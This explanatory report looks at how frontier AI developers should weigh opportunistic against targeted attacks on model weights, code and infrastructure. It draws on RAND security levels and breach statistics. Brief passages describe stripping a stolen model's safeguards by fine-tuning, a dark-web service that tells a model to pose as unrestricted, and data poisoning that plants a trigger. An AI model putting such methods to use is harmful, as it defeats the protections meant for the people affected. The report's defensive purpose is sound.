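# Opportunistic and Targeted Attacks on AI Model Weights and Infrastructure: Which Should Frontier Developers Plan For?

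## What separates an opportunistic attack from a targeted one?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Like any large company, they face constant attempts to break into their computers. Most attempts are opportunistic, meaning the attacker looks for systems that are easy to enter and does not much care who owns them. A few are targeted, meaning the attacker has chosen a particular company and keeps trying after the first methods fail. The distinction matters for planning because a defence that sends an opportunist elsewhere may only delay a targeted attacker.

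### What there is to steal

A developer's most discussed asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights because they combine everything expensive about making a model: the data, the research and above all the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and needs only processors and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, to run the model. RAND put the cost of the processing below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

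A developer cannot recall model weights once someone else has copied them. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users and fix faults for everyone at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting sites can take down weights that a developer has published, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can keep it or post it again. A stolen copy is no easier to get back, and the developer may not know who has it.

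A thief who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can easily switch these off. Others are refusal habits that the developer trains into the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that training on a few dozen examples can remove these in minutes.

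Weights are not the only thing worth taking, and for many attackers they are not the most attractive:

- Source code and research ideas show how to build the next model, which weights mostly do not. They are also small enough to leave in an engineer's head. In September 2026, as Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported, code from the French developer Mistral was on sale; the company denied a new break-in, and the code resembled material from a leak in May.
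- Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to log in, open the way to everything else and also sell well on their own.
- Computing power is expensive, and an intruder can use it without carrying anything away.
- Customer data includes whatever people and companies have typed or uploaded.
- Control over a model's behaviour may be worth more than a copy of it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, list attackers who want to slow a system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. They also describe an experiment in which tampered training data taught a model to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a yellow square was stuck to it.
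- Destruction is a goal too. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reported on malicious software built to destroy model files.

### The vocabulary of attack

A threat model specifies which attackers, goals and methods a defence should withstand, and which it need not. For example, a developer might prepare for extortion gangs and resentful employees but accept that a foreign intelligence service would probably get in.

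The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave a standard pair of examples of opportunistic and targeted attacks in *Sony Made It Easy, but Any of Us Could Get Hacked* (2014). The thieves who broke into the American retailer Home Depot were opportunistic, because they wanted a large database of card numbers and any large retailer would have done. The group that broke into Sony Pictures the same year was targeting Sony in particular. It published the studio's emails and made threats over a film satirising North Korea's leader, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

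A commodity weakness is a widely known flaw that is cheap to exploit, such as an easily guessed password. A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows of before the maker has a fix for it. A zero-day in a web browser, for instance, might let a malicious page run a program on an employee's laptop. Zero-days were already selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds a decade ago, according to *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Once a zero-day becomes public, other attackers build reusable tools for it, sometimes within days, and it becomes a commodity weakness on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

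A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, hardware or services they trust. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to a public software library, with the same name as a real component of the machine-learning toolkit PyTorch. Installation programs fetched the fake by default, and it sent users' files to the attacker.

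An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it or is made to, such as a researcher who copies the weights under threat of blackmail. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, illustrated the risk in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure that each one is honest. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 64%.

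### Choice of victim, skill and persistence

Schneier's essay places attackers on two separate axes, skill and focus, although people often assume that targeted attacks are more skilled than opportunistic ones. Focus can be divided into how the attacker chooses a victim and how long the attacker persists. For the defender's purposes, an intruder who picks a company by name but gives up at the first obstacle is not very different from an opportunist. The definition of a targeted attack should therefore include both the choice of a specific victim and persistence, but not skill.

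| Case | How the attacker picks the victim | Skill the break-in takes | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state enters one developer's network through an unpatched server | By name | Low, with much more in reserve | High |
| A criminal gang pursues one company | By name | Moderate, often with bought or borrowed tools | High while a payout looks likely |
| A mass campaign uses a zero-day | Whoever runs the flawed software | High | Low: blocked attackers move on |

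The case most likely to mislead is a state breaking in through an unpatched server. According to NCSC, attackers at every level of skill frequently try commodity tools first. A zero-day becomes much less useful once a defender notices it, so a capable attacker has no reason to use one where a guessed password would work. A crude break-in is therefore weak evidence that the attacker is unskilled.

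An attacker doesn't have to be a government to pursue a single victim. Schneier's examples of skilled and focused attackers include the hacker collective Anonymous, which went after the security firm HBGary Federal. He classed the mass use of zero-days as skilled but unfocused, and attributed the breaches at Target and J.P. Morgan Chase to attacks of that kind, by people who would have been content with some other victim.

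An operation can also begin as a broad sweep and become targeted. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that investigators link to Russian intelligence slipped a backdoor into an update for widely used network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The attack went no further at most of them, but the attackers chose some 200, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and directed each of those intrusions by hand. Nevo put the period of undetected access at around 14 months. A developer caught in such a sweep cannot assume that the attackers will stay uninterested once they see whose network they are in.

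RAND's scale of operational capacity combines skill, money and time into a single ranking, from amateurs up to a leading state's top-priority operations. A single ranking is convenient for setting standards, but the separate dimensions better explain why defences fail. Against an opportunist, what matters is how a company's security compares with that of other targets. Schneier argued that if Home Depot had been better protected, its attackers would have moved on to an easier company. Being better protected than others doesn't help against a skilled attacker who wants one particular victim, because the defence has to beat that attacker's skill. Schneier thought that it often does not, though good security still makes such attacks slower, more expensive and riskier.

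### Who gains from stolen weights

In Nevo's account, less capable attackers mostly want money or amusement. States want intelligence, technology and sometimes disruption. A former insider interviewed in *How much should the UK worry about cyberattacks* (2025) guessed that NCSC spends the great majority of its time on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, while Chinese state-sponsored attackers still concentrate on things like intellectual property. The speaker acknowledged that this was an outsider's impression, but it is consistent with these motives.

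A criminal gang that obtained a frontier model's weights would find it hard to make money from them. The obvious way is to sell access to the model, but Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, doubts that even Russia could do this at a profit. The seller would need many specialised processors and would be competing with the developer, whose scale keeps its costs down.

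The gang would also face competition from other criminals. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that an underground market in AI access is growing, according to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026). Google's researchers found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, which would cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a new login if the developer bans the first one. These sellers pay nothing for computing, since the bill goes to the account's owner or the developer, so a gang running its own stolen copy could hardly match their prices.

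Paying customers may also be scarce. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that the Russian security firm Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined leaked code from an underground service advertising an AI for hackers. The service was running a freely available Mistral model with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. Of its more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 had paid. Such services charge between $60 and $700, so one payment from each buyer would bring in $12,000 to $140,000. The product was close to a fraud, and a real frontier model might sell better. But buyers in this market have trouble telling a real frontier model from a fake, which lowers what they will pay for either.

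The remaining option is to sell the whole file, presumably to a government. Banerjee supposes that some states might pay $100 million or more but doubts the figure because models that anyone can download are not far behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts their lag at only several months. Every buyer could also resell the file. A thief who offered the model publicly would be easy to catch. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a distinctive way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service.

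However, a gang could benefit from stolen weights without selling them. It could strip the model's safeguards and use it privately to break into other companies, perhaps on somebody else's hardware, since Hultquist reports that both criminal and state-backed groups already run their own models on servers they have broken into. The benefit over using a free model would depend on how much more capable the stolen one is. No theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, so all of this is based on reasoning about incentives, not on observed prices.

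Extortion is an easier way for criminals to profit from a developer than selling stolen weights, because they can demand money from the developer instead of finding a buyer. Good backups weaken a threat to destroy model files, but they don't protect against a threat to publish them. So a gang with no use for the weights might still steal them to demand a ransom.

Attackers can profit from stolen keys and hijacked processors without negotiating. For *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) set up decoy AI servers for the security firm Pillar and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. These were attempts on decoys, not successful thefts, but they had a complete business behind them. According to the security firm Sysdig, the attackers use automated scans to find AI services left open to the internet, check what each one can do, and then resell the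 access. They don't need to care whether the victim is a frontier developer or a small business. Hultquist noted that companies that have just adopted AI make good targets because a sudden jump in computing use looks normal to them.

A state, by contrast, can use a stolen model itself, so it does not have to undercut anyone's prices or find customers. If the model runs only inside a government laboratory, the developer cannot try the secret phrase on it. Nevo estimated that stolen models might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. Banerjee sees the most value in unreleased models, particularly if they speed up AI research, since a lagging country could use one to catch up.

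States have easier ways to get some of a model's abilities than stealing its weights. One is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. If the accusation is right, demand for frontier capabilities is strong enough to motivate large operations, but some of it can be met without the risk of a break-in. States therefore have the most reason to steal weights when they can't distill the model, which again points to unreleased models. Anyone planning serious harm also has a strong reason to steal weights. Nevo worried that a model able to help with something terrible would still be able to do so after its maker had moved on to a better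 one.

### The planning question

Basic measures such as quick patching and careful handling of keys help against all attackers. Beyond these, defences against opportunistic and targeted attacks compete for each additional engineer and month of work. An engineer could search the whole company for forgotten servers and exposed keys, or rebuild the systems around the weights so that even a trusted employee cannot copy them. Commercial incentives favour the search. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that threats from states exceed what any single company can address, and that some of the necessary measures make no commercial sense for a company acting alone.

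A developer still has to choose which attacker to design its security around, because it has a fixed number of security staff and its researchers will accept only so much delay. The choice is between an opportunistic attacker, who will take whatever access is easy to get, and a targeted one, who wants that developer's models and will keep trying.

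## How do security levels sort attackers and defences?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, sorts attacks into five categories by the resources behind them, and defences into five levels, each meant to stop the category with the same number. These levels are widely used to describe how well a developer protects its models. A company at security level 3, for example, should be able to keep out a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. Because opportunists and states are on the same scale, a developer can see roughly how much more protection it needs against a state than against an opportunist.

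### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four more used to. The rest were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The team also reviewed academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and news coverage, mainly to support its statements with real cases.

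The team drew up a list of 38 attack vectors from these sources, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to a copy of the weights. They fall into nine categories, ranging from running unauthorised code on the company's machines to breaking into its buildings and recruiting its staff. Most of the vectors have been used against real systems in documented cases. The team included a few others because several experts reported secret cases, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

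The experts then estimated how feasible each vector would be for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. They saw draft scores, commented on them and argued about them in workshops. The published scores are only loosely rounded averages, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND instead settled on what it called a "center of mass" of opinion. It overruled an expert only where the evidence directly contradicted their claim, as when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

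RAND relied on judgement because the public record is incomplete. Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting only publicly known attacks would therefore make skilled attacks look rarer and harder than they are.

### Five categories of attacker

RAND defines each category of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money that go into a single operation.

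| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Who typically does this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; skilled hackers making completely untargeted attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority work |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal gangs, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access |
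| OC4 | 100, including experts in spying and physical break-ins | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities |

The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already has. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence service that already has one can reuse it against another victim for much less, so a state's attack may cost it far less than an outsider would estimate.

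The categories describe operations, so one group can appear in several of them. A skilled gang's operation counts as OC1 when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies, as OC2 when it puts moderate effort into a low-priority victim, and as OC3 when ten of its members spend months on one developer. RAND formally ranks operations by resources, but in practice an attacker moves up the ranking by concentrating on a victim.

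Opportunistic professionals sit at OC2, and the boundary between opportunistic and targeted attacks falls roughly between OC2 and OC3. OC3 covers gangs, industrial spies and insiders, and states begin at OC4. A developer that thinks only about opportunists and states will overlook the attackers at OC3.

RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a state could try to attack all of them without ranking them very high among its targets.

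### Which attacks each category can manage

A feasibility score stands for a range of probabilities. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. These are five of the 38 vectors:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
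| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising outside code that the developer uses in its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Nearly any attacker can exploit known flaws. An amateur with $1,000 has about an even chance of succeeding, and an attacker at OC2 does almost as well as a state. The flaw can also be on a machine the company doesn't own. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

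Money explains much of the pattern for zero-days. RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), puts the market price of a zero-day between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker could spend its whole budget on one of the cheapest, while an OC3 group has a much wider choice. Supply-chain attacks on code have the same scores as zero-days.

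RAND's estimate of the chance that bribery succeeds rises from the bottom of the scale at OC2 to 60–80% at OC3. Getting an agent hired takes patience as well as money, and RAND gave it a score of 1, the lowest, for every attacker less capable than a state. The chance is above 80% for a state's top-priority operation.

Across the full table, amateurs have at least a 20% chance of success with 10 of the 38 vectors, and opportunistic professionals with 15. The number rises to 29 for gangs and insiders (OC3), 37 for routine state operations (OC4) and all 38 for a state's top-priority operations (OC5). The number of vectors a developer has to worry about therefore increases most when it starts to plan for gangs and insiders, well before it plans for states. With a stricter cutoff of 60%, the numbers are 0, 2, 13, 18 and 29, and there is also a large gap between a state's routine operations and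 its top-priority ones.

The ten vectors an amateur could use are mostly familiar: unpatched software, weak or exposed passwords, deceived employees, badly configured systems and forgotten copies of sensitive files. One vector is a physical device, a USB cable that anyone can buy for $180 and that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

Methods at the other end include building a secret weakness into an encryption standard, reading data from a machine's electrical emissions, and armed break-ins. In its text, RAND counts eight vectors that only states can realistically use. Its table has nine if one includes a military takeover of the building, which scores above the minimum only for OC5.

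RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights. A complete theft usually needs several such steps, so none of these scores is the chance that a developer loses its weights. RAND also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with the lowest level of security, so a developer that patches quickly is at much lower risk than the top row of the table suggests. At OC3, the score is for whichever attacker is best at the method, and a gang may be poor at something that an insider finds easy.

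However, the scores describe a single attempt, and opportunists make many. Small chances add up, as they do with Nevo's 50 employees. If 50 independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, because 50 attackers looking for the same unpatched server will all fail if there isn't one. Still, a score of 1 does not mean a developer can ignore the attack.

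### What each security level adds

RAND generally placed a defensive measure at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the attack it prevents, then adjusted the result with the experts. Programmes to catch disloyal staff, for instance, start at SL3, which fits the jump in the bribery scores between OC2 and OC3. The main additions at each level are these:

- **SL1** is ordinary business security. Staff need a second proof of identity besides a password, the company updates its software moderately often, and it logs who opens sensitive files. RAND considered this unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.
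- **SL2** does the basics thoroughly. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, the company tracks every copy, and staff use physical security keys for sensitive access. Outside experts test the defences, and the company invites outsiders to report flaws.
- **SL3** assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access. Fewer people can reach the weights, and they do so through restricted software that makes copying hard. The company watches for insiders, sets decoys and hires an elite outside team to attack it.
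- **SL4** moves the most important protections from software into hardware. The company isolates the storage and limits how fast data can physically leave it. Special processors keep the weights protected even while the model runs, a technique called confidential computing. The company also vets its investors.
- **SL5** keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for running models at this level, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is meant to keep it possible by 2028 or 2029.

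The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to transfer, which gives the security team time to notice.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state may have many zero-days. If an attacker has an even chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. One administrator with control over several layers could let an attacker through all of them.

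The levels are cumulative, so a developer with guarded, isolated hardware but unpatched office computers has not reached SL4. RAND designed them this way because different categories of attack are often separate ways to reach the weights. More spending on software security does not make up for a guard who takes bribes, and protecting the main copy of the weights well does little good if someone has left another copy elsewhere.

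The scale therefore puts basic defences first, because every category of attacker can exploit their absence, including a state that would prefer to save its zero-days. But they aren't enough, because SL2 is aimed at opportunists and leaves out insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

RAND generally recommends making one security level work well before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. But it notes that a company needing to climb several levels within a few years may have to start on the slowest measures straight away, alongside the basics. A developer can patch a server in an afternoon, but changing a data centre's design may take years. So even a developer that puts the basics first has to decide early whether it will eventually need to withstand attacks by a state.

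### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

RAND's original scale covers only the theft of weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. One example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots far more useful. Such ideas halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

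A stolen idea can't be run like a stolen model, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using it takes computing power, data and skilled engineers, so it is most useful to rival companies and states. An attacker without those resources could still sell the idea to someone who has them.

Ideas are harder to guard than weights, mainly because they are spread across a company's code, documents, chat messages and slides, and its researchers' heads. At SL2 the weights stay on servers, which rules out every attack that starts with a stolen laptop, but no company can keep its ideas in one place like this. Limits on outgoing data do not help much either, because an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most important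 ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

RAND's new list has 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from the earlier framework, with some changes, and six are new. The additions include departing employees, people who draw secrets out of researchers in conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. Elaborate surveillance also matters more here, because a hidden camera is of little use for copying a terabyte of model weights but could capture a diagram on a whiteboard.

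The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person can give away everything. There are again five levels, matched to the same attackers. At level two, teams informally restrict sensitive work to those who need it. Level three adds formal compartments with lists of who may enter. At level four, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets hired should reach only one area of research. At level five, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

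This is a serious drawback for a research company, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was expensive but necessary against capable states. They disagreed about whether it was worth it. A developer does not have to protect everything this strongly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

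The experts also rated several ways of stealing ideas as feasible for every category of attacker, even amateurs. These included exploiting exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, deceiving employees, and compromising software libraries, all of which work mainly because of defenders' mistakes. A state may want a developer's ideas more than any other attacker does, but it may not need a state's skills to get them. The case for getting basic security right is therefore at least as strong for ideas as it is for weights.

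### How far to trust the scale

The scale is most reliable at its lower levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on what weak attackers can do and on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed much more about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Most of the money spent on SL4 and SL5 is wasted if the first group is right, and no system can reach SL5 if the second is. RAND is suitably cautious in defining an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

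The experts also agreed more about which measures to include at each level than about which of them matter most. A developer that can afford only half of the SL3 measures this year therefore can't use the scale to decide which half to choose. The experts even disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless the company cut the number to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

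The 2024 and 2026 scores also don't measure quite the same thing. In 2024, experts estimated feasibility on a five-point scale tied to probabilities. In 2026, experts gave a yes-or-no judgement on each attack, and the researchers combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score in 2026 may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that it was likely to succeed. Attacks through outside code, for example, scored 1 for amateurs in 2024 and high for everyone in 2026. That might reflect a real change, but it might also come from differences in the question, the experts or what was being stolen.

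People nevertheless use the levels as grades. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection has some force whatever the true level is, because an outsider can't easily see how many people can read the weights, whether anyone checks the access logs or whether an old copy remains on a forgotten server, and each of these could change the grade.

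Developers can use the levels just as loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one company's promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" as vague. The company had explained that it was adopting RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. The framework allows this, because RAND describes its lists of measures as benchmarks and accepts that a company may reach the same goal in other ways, but it makes the promise hard to check. In a separate study of industries such as nuclear power and health care, RAND found that effective compliance regimes need set requirements and ways to verify and enforce them, all under a capable institution, and the security levels supply at most the requirements.

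RAND's analysis covers theft but leaves out attacks that tamper with a model or disable it. It also does not try to cover the hijacking of processors or customer accounts, which is among the crimes that opportunists have most reason to commit. A high security level would make many of these attacks harder, but the scores don't measure how likely they are, so a developer could not use RAND's table to compare the expected losses from opportunistic and targeted attackers.

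Finally, the scores date from 2024, and attackers have since gained much better AI tools. RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change quickly, including distillation and the deception of employees. It gave distillation a score of only 2 for both gangs and routine state operations. In September 2026, US agencies said that six Chinese companies had been distilling models on an industrial scale. If they were right, that score now looks too low, though RAND may have meant a closer copy than those companies needed.

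Finding zero-days was not among the seven. Yet in May 2025 Thiergart described how someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. One discovery doesn't prove that amateurs can do the same, but Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expected AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. In *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, Sabin (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations warned publicly in August 2026 of growing AI-enabled attacks.

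The measures needed to reach a security level can change even if the level's definition stays the same. SL2 means protection against most opportunistic professionals. In 2024 such an attacker had a 20–40% chance of finding and using a zero-day against an average company, compared with 60–80% for a major gang. If a cheap AI model gives opportunistic professionals the same chance as a major gang, a developer that has completed every item on RAND's SL2 list may no longer be at SL2.

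## What do breach statistics say, and what do they miss?

Unlike RAND's scores, which are experts' estimates of what attackers could do, breach statistics are records of what investigators have found attackers doing. They are a better guide to how attackers get in than to who they are, because careful attackers are the least likely to appear in them. This matters because the figures seem to favour planning for opportunists. In the largest collection, states account for only about 15% of the breaches by outsiders whose type investigators could establish, and organised criminals for most of the rest.

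### Where the numbers come from

The broadest collection is the *2026 DBIR* (2026), the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the American telecoms company Verizon. It covers almost 32,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, meaning confirmed cases of someone obtaining data without permission. Verizon combines its own investigations with public reports and with records from about 100 contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms, and sorts everything into one set of categories.

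Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on a narrower set of cases. Its figures come from more than 500,000 hours that Mandiant, a Google company, spent investigating break-ins for clients in 2025. The report describes these cases as targeted attacks, but some began when one group infected many systems and later passed its access to another group, so the attackers had not chosen all of these victims in advance.

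The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It had 1,526 entries in February 2026. The catalogue counts flaws rather than break-ins, so one entry may represent a few victims or thousands. Verizon combined the catalogue with scans of more than 13,000 organisations to see how quickly they install fixes.

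Verizon's percentages are shares of known breaches, not probabilities of being attacked. Ransomware played a part in 48% of the breaches, but that doesn't mean any organisation has a 48% chance of suffering it, as the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, someone notices it and the details reach a contributor.

### How attackers get in

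Verizon and Mandiant both record the first step of each break-in. Verizon leaves out mistakes and misuse by staff. Mandiant leaves out cases where it could not identify the first step, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek reported the Mandiant figures used below for stolen credentials and earlier compromises.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
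|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Sending a deceptive message (phishing) | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving someone in conversation | 6% | 11% (phone calls only) |
| Using access from an earlier compromise | No separate figure | 10% |

Software flaws rank first in both Verizon's and Mandiant's data, with almost the same share. Mandiant is not among Verizon's listed contributors, so the agreement gives the finding some support, though both probably saw some of the same mass campaigns. The other rows agree less well, partly because the two organisations define their categories differently.

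The trend is less certain than the ranking. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%. But Verizon added deception in conversation to its list of first steps in the 2026 edition, and without that change the share for credentials would have been 16%. The sample also grew, from 12,195 breaches in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) to more than 22,000, partly because Verizon collected more data in bulk on public extortion and espionage campaigns. Mandiant has ranked software flaws first for six years running, so their lead doesn't depend on one year's data.

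Looking only at the first step also understates the importance of stolen credentials. Attackers used them at some stage in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, three times the share in which they used them to get in. Verizon also had data on how user accounts and permissions connect inside companies. At 16% of the organisations, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least about an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator's account or system. Someone stealing model weights would usually need a step like this, since few ordinary accounts have access to the weights.

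Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved a third party, up from 30% the year before. This category covers much more than supply-chain attacks. It includes break-ins at a company that stores the victim's data or through a supplier's connection to the victim. It also includes most cases where the attacker exploited a flaw in a product the victim had bought, so it overlaps heavily with the 31% for software flaws. A breach through an unpatched firewall counts the same as one through a backdoor that spies slipped into an update, or through a worm spreading in public software packages.

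### How quickly attackers use new flaws

"Exploiting a software flaw" covers both zero-days and flaws that the victim could have patched, so the 31% does not measure commodity weaknesses alone. Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), which means that attacks often began before a fix or a public announcement existed. A minority of flaws that attackers found very early can pull such an average below zero. Verizon's review of 2025 mentions an analysis in which attackers had used 29% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue before public disclosure. Attackers began using the other 71% only after disclosure.

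Attackers also keep using flaws for years. Of the 991 flaws in the catalogue that Verizon found had detectable exploitation over the previous 12 months, nearly half were under attack almost constantly, on 96% of days on average, and about 80% of those dated from before 2024. These figures count attempts, not successful break-ins, but attackers would presumably stop trying if nobody were still vulnerable.

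Many organisations are slow to fix known flaws. In 2025 they completely fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws that scanners found on their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. One reason is that the typical organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11 in 2024. Even in the first week after detection, when the danger is greatest, organisations fixed only 30–40% of the affected machines. This rate has barely changed in four years, despite better tools and more pressure from regulators.

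A developer that patches within days would therefore fix flaws much sooner than most other targets, which is what matters against an opportunist. It would still be exposed to attackers who started exploiting the flaw a week before the fix came out.

### Who the attackers are

Verizon found state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of the breaches by outsiders that it could classify. Mandiant counts "threat clusters" instead of breaches. A cluster is a set of activity that seems to belong together, and it counts once whether it hit one company or a hundred. Of the clusters Mandiant observed in 2025, 41% were financially motivated and 16% were for espionage, compared with 55% and 8% in 2024. Because the two companies count different things, the similarity between Verizon's 15% and Mandiant's 16% isn't evidence that either figure is right.

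Neither set of figures separates opportunistic attacks from targeted ones. Verizon and Mandiant sort attackers by type and motive, so a gang that spends months on one company goes into the same category as a gang that scans the whole internet. The best evidence that criminals are opportunistic comes from attacks on smaller companies. Where Verizon knew the size of a ransomware victim, 96% had fewer than 1,000 employees. Verizon concluded that many of these attackers cared little about the victim's industry or revenue and attacked companies whose credentials had been stolen or that had an unpatched device.

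This kind of attack is cheap because specialist brokers break into companies and sell the access, typically charging about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. Both prices are well within the $10,000 budget that RAND assumes for an OC2 attacker. Increasingly, groups pass access to partners without selling it. Mandiant found that the median time between one group's break-in and a second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, as the first group began installing its partner's tools during the original infection.

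The group that breaks in may not be the one that uses the access, which complicates the statistics. A break-in can start as an indiscriminate infection, and the access can later pass to someone with a particular interest in the victim.

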